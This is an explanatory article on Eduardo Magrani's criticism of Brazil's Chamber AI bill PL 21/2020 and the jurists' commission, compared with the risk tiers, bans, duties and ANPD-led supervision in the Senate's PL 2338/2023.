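# Eduardo Magrani on Brazil's AI bills PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023

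## Brazil's two AI bills and who Eduardo Magrani is

Eduardo Magrani is a Brazilian lawyer and scholar of technology law who commented in the press in 2021 and 2022 on Brazil's first attempts to write a general law on artificial intelligence. Those attempts have centred on two bills (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). PL 21/2020, the Chamber bill, passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, on 29 September 2021 and went no further than the Senate. PL 2338/2023, the Senate bill, began as a draft by a commission of jurists. It passed the Senate on 10 December 2024 and was still before the Chamber in November 2026.

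Magrani's comments concern the Chamber bill and the jurists' commission, and predate PL 2338/2023. He has no known public comments on the text of PL 2338/2023, so any opinion of it attributed to him is an inference from the criteria he had already set out.

### Magrani's career

Magrani studied law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), earning a first degree in 2010, a master's in 2014 and a doctorate in constitutional law in 2018. These dates come from Legal 500's *Mr Eduardo Magrani*, a directory profile from his years at the Brazilian firm Demarest. CCA, the Portuguese law firm he joined later, lists both PUC-Rio and Universidade Nova in Lisbon for the doctorate. The opening lines of CCA's biography instead attribute the doctorate to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the education list in the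 same biography contradicts it and the center's alumni page, *Eduardo Magrani*, describes him only as a former affiliate. He also did postdoctoral work on AI and data protection at the Technical University of Munich, which Legal 500 dates to 2020 and CCA to 2021.

Magrani worked in internet policy research before he became a partner in a large firm. He was at the Center for Technology and Society of the Getúlio Vargas Foundation (FGV) in Rio from 2010 to 2017, then was a coordinator at ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, until 2019. *Eduardo Magrani*, an undated biography from the Lisbon legal research centre CEDIS, credits him as a co-developer of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on rights and duties for internet use. It also lists him as an adviser on the national AI strategies of Germany and Brazil. His book *Entre Dados e Robôs* ("Between Data and Robots"), on ethics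 and privacy, came out in 2019.

Magrani became a partner at Demarest in 2020 and headed its work on privacy, technology, cybersecurity and intellectual property. CCA says he joined it in April 2022, so he was at Demarest when he commented in 2021, and which firm he was at when he commented in 2022 depends on the month. (CCA's list of his posts still marks the Demarest partnership as current, apparently a leftover from an older CV.) Both firms advised companies on AI, and such companies would have to obey whichever bill became law. It is hard to say whether this gave him an interest in lighter or stricter rules, because clients often want light rules but detailed ones bring compliance lawyers more work. The CEDIS biography also lists a secondment from CCA to Google as its regional legal counsel for Portugal. It gives no date, but the secondment can hardly have begun before he joined CCA,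 so it has no bearing on what he said in 2021.

In the same years, Magrani was president of the National Institute for Data Protection (INPD), which is separate from the state regulator, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD). CCA and Legal 500 give his title as president. An undated author page, Internet Policy Review's *Eduardo Magrani*, lists him as vice president, perhaps from a different year.

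By 2024 he was working mainly from Portugal but was still involved in the Brazilian debate. CCA announced that he would take part in two panels at a seminar in Brasília that March, held as part of the Senate's 200th anniversary. One panel was on constitutional design and the governing of digital technologies. A Senate committee was working on PL 2338/2023 at the time. He was still a senior consultant at the firm in April, according to CCA's *Eduardo Magrani speaker at the European Latin America Forum (ELAF) 2024* (2024). The firm's undated biography lists him as Senior Of Counsel and as a teacher at the Catholic University of Portugal and at FGV in São Paulo.

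### How a bill passes Congress

An ordinary bill in Brazil must pass both houses of Congress. A deputy's bill starts in the Chamber and a senator's bill starts in the Senate, and the other house then reviews it. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, if the reviewing house approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the President for signature or veto. If it rejects the text, the bill fails. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the house where it began, which makes Congress's final decision on whether to accept the changes.

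In each house, a member called the rapporteur (*relator*) takes charge of the bill, writes a report and recommends a text. If the original needs extensive changes, the rapporteur can propose a substitute (*substitutivo*), a single amendment that replaces the whole bill. The bill keeps its number and original author, but every article may change. "PL 2338/2023" can therefore mean the jurists' draft of May 2023 or the Senate's substitute of December 2024. The Chamber may yet add its own version, and a criticism of one version may not apply to a later one.

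### From PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in 2020, and the Chamber passed it in 2021. The Senate grouped it with two bills by senators, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021. In February 2022, the Senate created a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for all three bills instead of voting on any of them. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a scholar of data protection law, served as rapporteur. Magrani commented on both the commission and the Chamber bill.

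The jurists delivered their report in December 2022. Their draft had no legal standing until a member of Congress adopted it, and in May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as PL 2338/2023.

A temporary committee on AI took up the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. According to the Senado Federal's official log of proceedings, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, Gomes read a revised report on 4 July 2024, and the committee postponed its decision five days later. In September it held a hearing on self-regulation and good practices. The speakers included representatives of a Washington technology industry council and Brazil's National Confederation of Industry, as well as Ronaldo Lemos, director of ITS Rio, Magrani's former institute. Gomes revised his text again in late November and early December, and the committee adopted it on 5 December as a substitute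 text, numbered amendment 199.

The full Senate voted five days later. Senators had offered another 45 amendments on the floor, but they withdrew some, and Gomes recommended rejecting the rest. The Senate approved the substitute with one drafting change, to Article 44. The Senado Federal log records four senators against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Because the text was a substitute, it then went through a supplementary round of discussion. Nobody proposed further changes, and it was adopted without a second vote.

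In the same decision, the Senate declared the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and six other AI bills moot and archived them. If the Senate had written its new text into PL 21/2020, the bill would have returned to the Chamber, where it originated, and the deputies could have restored their 2021 wording. Because the Senate passed a senator's bill instead, senators will decide whether to keep any amendments the Chamber makes to PL 2338/2023.

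### In the Chamber since 2025

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. It went to a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The Chamber forms such committees to study one bill in place of several standing committees.

Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026. On 9 June the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to Lins (2026), *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, and Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Besides the missing report, Motta cited unfinished talks with the Senate and the Chamber's blocked agenda, which means that overdue priority business was holding up other votes. The talks matter because the Senate has the last word on the bill, so deputies have little to gain from amendments that senators will strike out.

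Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, while he was campaigning for the October general election, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, along with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber handles attached bills together because they cover the same subject, so Ribeiro has to deal with all of them. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) discussed its stage there and its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders.

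Deputies are also considering a separate AI framework, PL 2668/2025. The Chamber's communication committee approved it in August 2026, and it had three more committees to clear before a floor vote, according to an *O Globo* report carried in GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*. Like the Senate bill, it gives the ANPD the leading role and adds duties for high-risk systems, including periodic audits. It also sets prison terms of up to eight years for using unlabelled AI-generated content in fraud, election manipulation and certain other offences. Another technology bill moved ahead of both AI bills on 3 December 2026, when the Chamber approved rules on competition in digital markets, according to Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). That vote did not affect PL 2338/2023, though headlines about "regulating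 big tech" make the two easy to confuse.

### Risk-based regulation

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The rules depend more on the use than on the technique. For example, the same statistical method might sort holiday photographs or help diagnose cancer. A risk-based law would leave the first use nearly alone but require tests, records and human oversight for the second, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. It also bans some uses outright. PL 2338/2023 follows this pattern. Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a slide presentation on the Senate text, gives autonomous weapons as an example of a banned use and medical diagnosis as an example of a high-risk use.

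Tiered rules are attractive because they are proportionate, sparing a small company with a harmless product the paperwork meant for a hospital supplier. The difficulty is deciding which uses belong in which tier, since a use in the wrong tier carries either pointless duties or too few.

The best-known law of this type is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, had already borrowed much of its structure from European rules. It applies to some AI systems, because it lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. But the LGPD covers only personal data, and an AI system can cause harm without using any.

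### Fault-based and strict liability

Civil liability determines who pays for harm. Under fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), the injured person receives compensation only if the defendant acted negligently or intentionally. Under strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the defendant must pay even without being at fault. The injured person must still prove the harm and its cause, and the defendant can avoid liability by proving, for instance, that the injured person alone was to blame.

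Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour. Under a fault-based regime, the patient would have to prove carelessness, perhaps that the developer never tested the system on people of the patient's age or that the hospital ignored warnings. The defendants hold most of the evidence, and even an expert may struggle to explain why a complex model erred. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness, but a developer who took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay. Opponents argue that this raises prices and drives out small firms, which find such risks harder to insure. Presumed fault is a middle option in which the law assumes carelessness and the defendant must prove that there was none.

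Brazilian law already uses both fault-based and strict liability. The Civil Code of 2002 generally requires fault but imposes strict liability where a statute calls for it or where an activity is inherently risky to others. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 makes suppliers strictly liable for most defective products and services. An AI law therefore has to specify whether these rules stay in place or new ones apply to AI. The Chamber bill made fault the default, and much of the legal criticism of the bill focused on that choice.

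## What Magrani said about the Chamber bill and the jurists' commission, 2021–2022

In his published criticism of the Chamber bill, Magrani objected mainly that deputies had debated it too little, that it handled the concept of AI badly and that it paid too little attention to differences between sectors. He said less about liability. His two main interventions were comments to the legal news site ConJur after the September 2021 vote and to the trade site Portal Information Management on 1 April 2022. In the months between, he also wrote a column and co-wrote an article.

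### The national AI strategy

Before the vote, Magrani had made similar complaints about the national AI strategy (EBIA), a policy plan that the federal government published in April 2021. In an interview with Paiva (2021), *A EBIA é uma estratégia sem estratégia, diz Eduardo Magrani*, he said that the government did not understand how complex the concept of AI was, whereas the German and Colombian plans began with an analysis of it. He also criticised the public consultation, which the government had opened over the holidays at the end of 2019. He thought officials should have told contributors what became of their proposals and why.

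He also objected that the strategy left companies and universities to take the lead, and asked what the government's role was. His CEDIS biography lists him as an adviser on Brazil's AI strategy, so he may have been criticising a process he had taken part in.

### After the Chamber vote

Magrani disagreed with some AI companies that argued regulation would limit the technology. He told ConJur that this was not always so and that regulation could help. But he objected to the Chamber bill, which he said the deputies had approved without vigorous public debate. He considered it superficial and simplistic, with incomplete principles and some mistaken or insufficient concepts.

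The objection in ConJur's article to the lack of rules on liability, penalties and inspection came from another lawyer, Patricia Peck. She thought a very superficial law could do more harm than no law. She differed from Magrani on the definitions, counting the bill's clear concepts and principles in its favour.

Eight days after the vote, Demarest released a free guide to good practice in AI, coordinated by Magrani and another partner, Tatiana Campello. In Ti Bahia's *Demarest lança guia de boas práticas de inteligência artificial* (2021), Magrani said that many of the firm's clients were already developing AI products and wanted to know which principles other countries had adopted, and that companies using AI ethically would have an edge over competitors. The guide covers ethical principles, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and recommends concrete measures to reduce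 risk. It is voluntary, and the Chamber bill encouraged such guides as a form of self-regulation. Magrani evidently did not see them as a substitute for legislation, since he was asking for a better law in the same weeks.

On 12 November he returned to the bill in a column for MIT Tech Review. Deputies had passed it "unfortunately, with insufficient prior public discussion", wrote Magrani in *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial* (2021). Most of the column contrasts Brazil's national strategy with the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. He praised the proposal for sorting uses of AI by risk, with a sound method, but he had four criticisms of it:

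- It allowed many exceptions to its bans.
- Some bans depended on proof of manipulation or harm that would be hard to obtain.
- The criteria for high risk needed more detail.
- People had no effective way to contest an AI decision, and too little scope to have it reversed or obtain compensation.

The last of these is the closest he came in these texts to discussing who pays for harm, and it is about the European proposal.

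Two months later, Leal and Magrani (2022) argued in *As leis de proteção de dados como vetores de salvaguarda no uso* that, with no AI law in force in Brazil, data protection law was the available safeguard for automated decisions. They compared the LGPD with the European data protection regulation, the GDPR. In principle, the GDPR protects people from decisions made wholly by machine that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an instant refusal of an online loan. The LGPD allows such decisions but lets people ask for a review whenever their interests are affected, and Leal and Magrani considered it broader on that point. They also saw a tension between machine learning, which needs a great deal of data and often reuses it, and the LGPD's rule that companies collect only what a stated purpose requires.

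### The April 2022 interview

Magrani's fullest criticism came just as the jurists' commission was starting work, in Portal Information Management's *Para regulação de Inteligência Artificial ser eficiente, é preciso mapear uso* (2022). The article still describes him as a Demarest partner. He repeated that the Chamber bill had lacked public debate, and made five further points:

- Brazil needed a better definition of AI if it wanted to regulate the technology effectively.
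- It should map risks and impacts in detail instead of generically. He cited the European debate, where the rules set out what companies must do according to the risk.
- It should follow international regulatory trends, as it had with the LGPD. He suggested the French and German AI strategies as references.
- It should map uses and risks by sector, because AI in health is very different from AI in industry, education or work. Responsibilities could then differ between sectors where necessary.
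- The debate needed more diversity, both of people and of organisations.

He also said that the law should give industry the legal certainty to develop the technology, and that this was not happening because legislators lacked a strategic and sectoral view. This argument is more business-minded than the others but supports the same conclusion, since a company that wants certainty may prefer detailed duties to vague ones.

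Magrani's specific complaints were about the bill that the Chamber had already passed, and his remark about diversity described the debate as it stood on 1 April. He was not judging the work of the commission, which had yet to hold its hearings.

### Testing the criticisms against the bill

The bill that the Chamber passed had only ten articles, according to the 2024 report by Senator Gomes, and most of them set out aims, principles and guidelines for public authorities. Palhares (2021), in *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal*, summarised the principles, which included human-centredness, non-discrimination, transparency, security and accountability. The list also included freedom of business models and the encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct, according to Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial*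 (2021).

Magrani's criticism of the definition is only partly fair. Portal Information Management reported him as saying that the bill lacked a technical definition of AI, but Article 2 contained one. It covered computer-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with their surroundings, producing predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. It gave examples of techniques in the same three groups as the European proposal of April 2021: machine learning, systems based on logic or knowledge, and statistical and optimisation methods.

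Article 2 still left room for the "better" definition he asked for. It excluded automation that merely follows preset parameters and cannot learn, but it included knowledge-based systems, many of which apply rules written by hand. If such a system decided who qualified for a welfare benefit, lawyers could argue either way about whether the law applied.

His complaint that the bill treated risk generically is better supported. Article 6 required any regulation to be proportionate to a system's concrete risks, weighed against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. The bill did not list high-risk uses or attach duties to them. A company selling diagnostic software could not have learned from it what tests to run or what records to keep, which also supports Magrani's point about legal certainty.

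The bill did take account of sectors, however. Article 6 left public action to the body responsible for each field and allowed specific rules only when absolutely necessary. This suits health, where the agency Anvisa already regulates medical devices. It suits education and work less well, two of Magrani's other examples, because they have ministries but no comparable regulatory agency. Magrani wanted legislators to map uses and risks by sector, but the bill left that task to whichever regulators existed.

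The bill set no penalties of its own. In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a submission to the jurists from the internet research institute IRIS, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) objected that key principles had little force and that breaking them had no consequences under the text. The LGPD, which Magrani held up as a precedent, allows fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. Magrani did not call for fines in the AI bill, though following the LGPD's example would have meant including them.

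### The case for a short law

Luisa Canziani, the Chamber's rapporteur, defended the text on the floor by saying it drew on the world's best experience in regulating AI, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*. Magrani also appealed to foreign practice, and each had some grounds for doing so. The bill's definition owed much to foreign models, and its principles resembled those adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the deputies left out the part of the European proposal that Magrani most admired, the graded list of risks with duties attached. The French and German strategies he recommended would not have supplied this, because they are policy plans and do not impose duties on companies.

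There are good reasons to keep an AI law short. The technology changes faster than Congress can amend a statute, so a detailed list of dangerous uses may soon be out of date. Sector regulators know their fields better than deputies do, and companies would still have to follow consumer law and the LGPD. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion article from about August 2023, rated the Chamber bill above two older Senate bills and warned against copying Europe.

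This approach is weak because it depends on regulators to write the missing rules, and the bill discouraged them from doing so unless absolutely necessary. Magrani's article with Leal shows how much existing law could help, but only for systems that use personal data.

### Two technical notes from before the vote

Two groups of specialists had made some of the same criticisms while the bill was still in the Chamber. Both were writing about Deputy Bismarck's original sixteen-article text, which had separate articles on people's rights and on the duties of those who develop or use AI. The version that passed omitted those articles, so it was weaker on rights and duties than the text they had criticised.

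Carvalho, Queiroz and colleagues wrote *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020* (2022) for a centre on the judiciary at FGV, where Magrani had once worked. They objected to the urgency procedure, which speeds a bill to a floor vote, because specialists had not yet reached even a minimal consensus. For comparison, they noted that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before making its proposal, including 406 from citizens and 352 from companies or business associations. They called for more hearings, new consultations and a working group.

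Their criticism of the definition was more technical than Magrani's. They argued that AI is a field of knowledge and that regulating its use is like passing a law on the use of trigonometry. They said a law should instead cover tools that make decisions. They also found the phrase "objectives defined by man" too vague, but the European definition they quoted as a model has nearly the same phrase, which weakens this objection. Their alternative defined AI-based systems as those that use AI algorithms, which is close to circular.

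Data Privacy Brasil (2021), a research and training organisation, concentrated on enforcement. It thought the bill relied too heavily on principles to work as a law and favoured economic aims too much over fundamental rights. But it argued that when even experts cannot tell how a system reached a result, principles can still guide developers and give the public something to appeal to until regulators know enough to write specific duties. It proposed combining principles with firmer rules, including minimum contents for impact reports, in which developers would describe a system's risks and how they planned to reduce them.

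Carvalho and colleagues considered the original text a real legal framework that imposed duties on everyone it covered, while Data Privacy Brasil thought it had little binding force. Both wanted stronger enforcement, and Carvalho and colleagues pointed to the European proposal's fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

The notes support Magrani on the lack of debate, except that the Chamber had held at least one public hearing, before its science and technology committee. Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, spoke there. Specialists who had followed the bill closely still thought there had been too little debate.

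### How far the jurists' commission answered him

The commission's process was much more open. In the justification for PL 2338/2023, Senator Pacheco reported that the commission had heard more than 70 specialists at its hearings and an international seminar, and received 102 written submissions. The commission also had the Senate's staff study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries, which is close to the international comparison Magrani wanted.

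The opening panel of the hearings addressed his first concern, discussing which concept of AI would suit the law and whether the law needed to define AI at all, according to the Senado Federal transcript. The commission devoted three panels to concepts and classification before turning to the impacts of AI the next day. Later sessions included one on competition, consumers, research and copyright, and the tenth panel was on civil liability.

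Speakers came from business, universities and government. According to the Senado Federal record, one session in May 2022 had guests from the Ministry of Economy, Meta and ITS Rio, along with Bruno Magrani of Zetta, an association of financial technology companies. Bruno and Eduardo Magrani are different people, but their shared surname makes it easy to credit Eduardo with Bruno's testimony.

Eduardo Magrani is not known to have testified or made a written submission to the commission. Patricia Peck Pinheiro submitted *Constribuição* [sic] (2022) in May and replaced it with an updated version in June, after the commission extended its deadline. Other contributors included the law firm TozziniFreire Advogados, with *Carta à Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the internet policy group LAPIN (2022), and the university society AIRES PUCRS, which wrote jointly with law and philosophy professors.

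The commission's membership was narrower than its list of speakers. All 18 members were legal experts, so computer scientists, doctors and teachers could advise the commission but had no vote on its draft. One member, Bioni, was an early critic of the Chamber bill who then helped write its replacement. In a University of Brasília dissertation on the AI debate, Ana Luiza de Oliveira Gomes concluded that the process succeeded technically but lacked democratic legitimacy because it excluded vulnerable voices. Her conclusion is about the wider debate and may not apply equally to the commission, but it is close to Magrani's complaint about diversity.

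It is less clear whether the commission met the standard Magrani had set for the EBIA consultation. Pacheco reported that the jurists had analysed each submission individually and sorted them by proposal. Magrani had wanted officials to go further and explain their choices to contributors.

Complaints about participation continued after the commission finished. ITS Rio (2024) asked the Senate for a broad consultation on PL 2338/2023, citing the preparation of the Marco Civil and the LGPD as examples. In 2025 the Chamber chose Canziani to chair its special committee on the Senate bill. According to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025), she promised a more technical and plural debate, divided by segment, that would include developers and business representatives.

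## Risk categories and supervision: Magrani's criteria and PL 2338/2023

In an interview with APDPO, the Portuguese association of data protection officers, Magrani described what an AI law should settle. *Entrevista a Eduardo Magrani* is undated, but it must fall between April 2022 and early 2024, because he was already a consultant at CCA and expected the AI Act to pass soon. He discussed Europe and did not mention Brazil.

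### The APDPO interview

Magrani said legislators should start by defining AI. He thought no perfect definition existed, but that lawmakers, companies, public bodies and civil society needed some basic agreement on one. A poor definition could make a law ineffective, or disproportionate because it regulated things it should not.

Legislators also had to decide whether to ban some uses of AI, and they had to look for gaps in existing law. Magrani gave the example of the GDPR, which covers only personal data. AI systems also learn from other kinds of data, and he warned that they could discriminate against people without using any personal data.

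He thought ethical principles such as justice, transparency and non-discrimination could reduce these risks, but that specific regulation was also needed. In the English version of CCA Law Firm's *Interview with Eduardo Magrani*, he says that Europe "is going in a good direction" with its risk-based rules and bans. This is more favorable than his November 2021 column. He did not repeat the column's four criticisms to APDPO, and it is unclear whether he had changed his mind or was only being brief.

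Magrani is not known to have commented on PL 2338/2023 or on which body should supervise AI, so any comparison of his criteria with the bill is an inference.

### The bill's definition of AI

Senator Gomes's last report to the Senate committee, the *Complementação de Voto* of December 2024, contains the full text of the bill. Senators could still change the text before the floor vote, so some details may differ in the version that passed.

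Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data or information it receives, how to generate results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its autonomy may vary, and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. The slides from the Câmara dos Deputados give the same definition for the text the Senate passed. The wording is close to the OECD's revised 2023 definition, which also shaped the AI Act's.

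The key word is "infers". A model that estimates a borrower's risk from past loans draws an inference, whereas a spreadsheet that adds up a column only follows instructions. Unlike the Chamber bill, Article 4 does not list techniques, so it should stay current for longer. But like that bill, it leaves unclear whether a welfare system that applies rules written by hand counts as AI. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, and the Senate bill has no such exclusion.

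A broad definition of AI causes fewer problems in PL 2338/2023 than Magrani feared, because few of the bill's duties apply to all AI. People affected by any system have the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful discrimination, but the heavier duties start with high-risk systems. The bill also exempts private non-commercial use, systems used solely for national defence, most research before a product reaches the market, and services that only store or transmit data.

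PL 2338/2023 fills the gap that Magrani saw in data protection law, since it applies whether or not a system uses personal data. Software that controls a city's water supply could be high-risk even if it holds no information about residents.

### Preliminary assessment and banned uses

A company can make a preliminary assessment of its own system's level of risk. This is optional for most systems, but developers of general-purpose and generative AI must do it. The assessment can give a company priority in conformity checks and count in its favour if it later faces a penalty. Skipping it does not lower a system's risk tier, and the authorities can reclassify a system after giving the company notice and a chance to defend itself.

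Article 13 bans uses of excessive risk:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, including by exploiting their vulnerabilities
- judging people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes
- enabling the production or spread of child sexual abuse material
- universal scoring of people by the state, where it is illegitimate or disproportionate, to decide their access to goods, services and public policies
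- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention
- live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with four exceptions

Magrani thought some of the European bans depended on proof that is hard to obtain. The Senate's ban on inducing harmful behaviour has the same weakness, because it covers systems built for that purpose and a company is unlikely to put such a purpose in writing.

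The scope of two other bans is less clear. The ban on autonomous weapons would mostly affect police and private use, because national defence is exempt. The ban on predicting crime overlaps with a high-risk category that allows administrative authorities to predict offences by profiling individuals, so a police force could not tell from the two clauses whether its profiling software was illegal or merely regulated.

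### High-risk uses

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, including selecting students, hiring and dismissing workers, deciding who qualifies for essential services, ranking emergency calls, assisting judges, helping with medical diagnosis and controlling borders. Several entries are conditional. Diagnostic software, for example, is high-risk only if it poses a "relevant risk" to people's physical and mental integrity. A system is exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the result.

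Regulators can add uses that meet at least one of eleven criteria, such as harm to vulnerable groups or harm that is hard to reverse. They must first allow public participation and analyse the rule's likely effects. Gomes argued that a closed list would go out of date and give an unfair advantage to companies whose dangerous uses it omitted. But an open list makes it harder for companies to predict their duties, and Magrani wanted legal certainty. The bill reduces this problem by requiring a transition period and a hearing for the industries affected.

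### Duties, impact assessments and penalties

Developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) have duties when the use is high-risk. Developers must keep records, test for safety and give deployers the information they need. Deployers must document their tests and human oversight, check the results for discrimination and reduce any bias they find. A deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the developer's duties, because a new purpose can change the risk.

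The bill also requires an algorithmic impact assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market. The assessment must cover the system's risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures taken against the risks and how well they work. The company must update the assessment throughout the system's life and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. If a public body cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks the assessment identifies, it must stop using the system.

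People affected by a high-risk system can request an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review. This partly answers Magrani's complaint about contesting decisions under the European proposal. But the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A company can also replace human supervision with other effective measures if it proves that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

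Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the system. Fines can reach 50 million reais per infringement or 2% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil. The drafting leaves it unclear whether the 50 million also caps the percentage. For a group with revenue of 10 billion reais in Brazil, the maximum fine could be either 50 million or 200 million. A company that develops or uses a banned system faces at least a fine and the suspension of some or all of its activities.

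### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The Senate lightened some duties in the jurists' draft but added bans.

| Subject | Bill as introduced, May 2023 | Committee text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Required for every system | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative AI |
| Right to an explanation | For people affected by any AI system | For people affected by high-risk systems |
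| Predicting who will commit crimes | High risk | Banned, though one high-risk entry overlaps |
| Autonomous weapons | No specific ban | Banned, outside national defence |
| Credit scoring | Listed as high risk | No separate entry |
| Live biometric identification by police | Only with a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation | Allowed in four situations without a further law |
| Coordinating authority | For the executive to choose | ANPD |

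Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) includes the traceability of decisions among its principles, as a way of assigning responsibility to a person or company. The 2024 list keeps auditability but has no separate principle of traceability.

### Face recognition on a phone and in a public square

The bill treats face recognition differently depending on how it is used. A phone compares the user's face with a stored template to confirm that the user is its owner. The bill calls this biometric authentication and excludes it from the high-risk list when its only purpose is to confirm one person's identity. The manufacturer would not have to conduct an impact assessment. People with darker skin could still invoke the general right to have unlawful bias corrected if the phone worked less well for them.

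Cameras that scan a public square compare every passer-by with a database. If they do so live, this is an excessive-risk use, and the bill bans it except for:

- gathering evidence in a criminal case, with a judge's prior authorisation, when no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor
- finding victims of crime or missing people, or responding to a serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety
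- catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison
- recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants or other court-ordered restrictions

Even then, the use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official must review each match. But the exception for arrest warrants is very wide. Police always have people to find, and a camera can find them only by scanning everyone who passes, so officials could use this exception to justify permanent surveillance of the square.

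The European proposal had three exceptions for live biometric identification, and the Senate bill has four, so Magrani's complaint about exceptions applies at least as strongly to the Senate bill.

The ban also covers only live identification, so it would not apply if police searched the same recording a day later, though they would still need an impact assessment. If a shop did the same, its system would not clearly fall under any entry in the high-risk list, which covers biometric systems only when they recognise emotions.

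### Who would supervise AI

The SIA divides supervision between the ANPD and the existing sector regulators. The ANPD coordinates and issues general rules, for example on how to carry out impact assessments and report serious incidents. Sector regulators write the specific rules for their fields, decide which uses in those fields count as high-risk and review companies' impact assessments. They do not answer to the ANPD, and their technical rules prevail within their fields. Where no sector regulator exists, the ANPD has full power to make rules, inspect and punish.

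For diagnostic software, this would probably mean that the ANPD set the general form of the impact assessment, while the health regulator Anvisa decided which products needed one and checked the results. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil, Palma (2025) likewise read the ANPD's main task as issuing general rules that give the system a minimum of uniformity.

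The ANPD had lobbied for the role. A draft from April 2024 left the choice of authority to the executive, and in May ANPD (2024) argued that it was the most suitable body to lead a hybrid system. The ANPD had an interest in that answer, but CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, also supported decentralised supervision under the ANPD. Two senators tried to remove the ANPD's power over unregulated fields, calling it an undue concentration of power. Gomes kept the power but clarified that it applies only where no sector regulator exists.

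Magrani's criteria do not settle whether the ANPD was the right choice. He stressed that AI law must go well beyond personal data, which is the ANPD's area of expertise. But the agency already deals with automated decisions under the LGPD, and a new one would take years to build.

In December 2025, the government sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA. Under the Constitution, only the President may propose laws that organise federal executive bodies, so a senator's bill that gives the ANPD new duties could be challenged in court. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, reproduced the government's bill for the Brazilian lawyers' institute, IAB, and noted that the government's bill changes the arrangements in PL 2338/2023.

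The main change is a council above the ANPD, made up of up to five ministers and the head of the ANPD. The council would approve strategic guidelines for the regulators to implement, and could require them to consider updating the high-risk list. This could resolve disputes between agencies, but it would give ministers influence over regulators who may have to penalise ministries for their own use of AI. Sector regulators would still oversee their own fields, and could require a qualified professional to take technical responsibility for a high-risk system.

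### Does this meet Magrani's call for sector mapping?

The Senate bill does part of the sector mapping that Magrani asked for in April 2022. Article 14 has entries for health, education and work, three of the four fields he named. It has none for the fourth, industry, though some industrial uses fall under critical infrastructure or the management of workers. Sector regulators then fill in the details. The Senate bill comes much closer to his request than the Chamber bill did.

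Education and work are again the difficult areas, since neither has an agency like Anvisa. The executive decides which bodies count as sector authorities. If it leaves out the education and labour ministries, the ANPD would have to judge school admissions and hiring software, although it specialises in neither field.

Magrani's request for sector mapping is mostly compatible with his praise for the AI Act, even though the Act applies across all sectors. The Act has one definition of AI and one set of risk tiers, but it groups many of its high-risk uses by field, including education, employment and border control. Magrani also told APDPO that AI was a cross-cutting technology that needed a holistic view, while noting a trend towards rules for specific fields and uses. He most likely wanted a general law that mapped sectors in detail.

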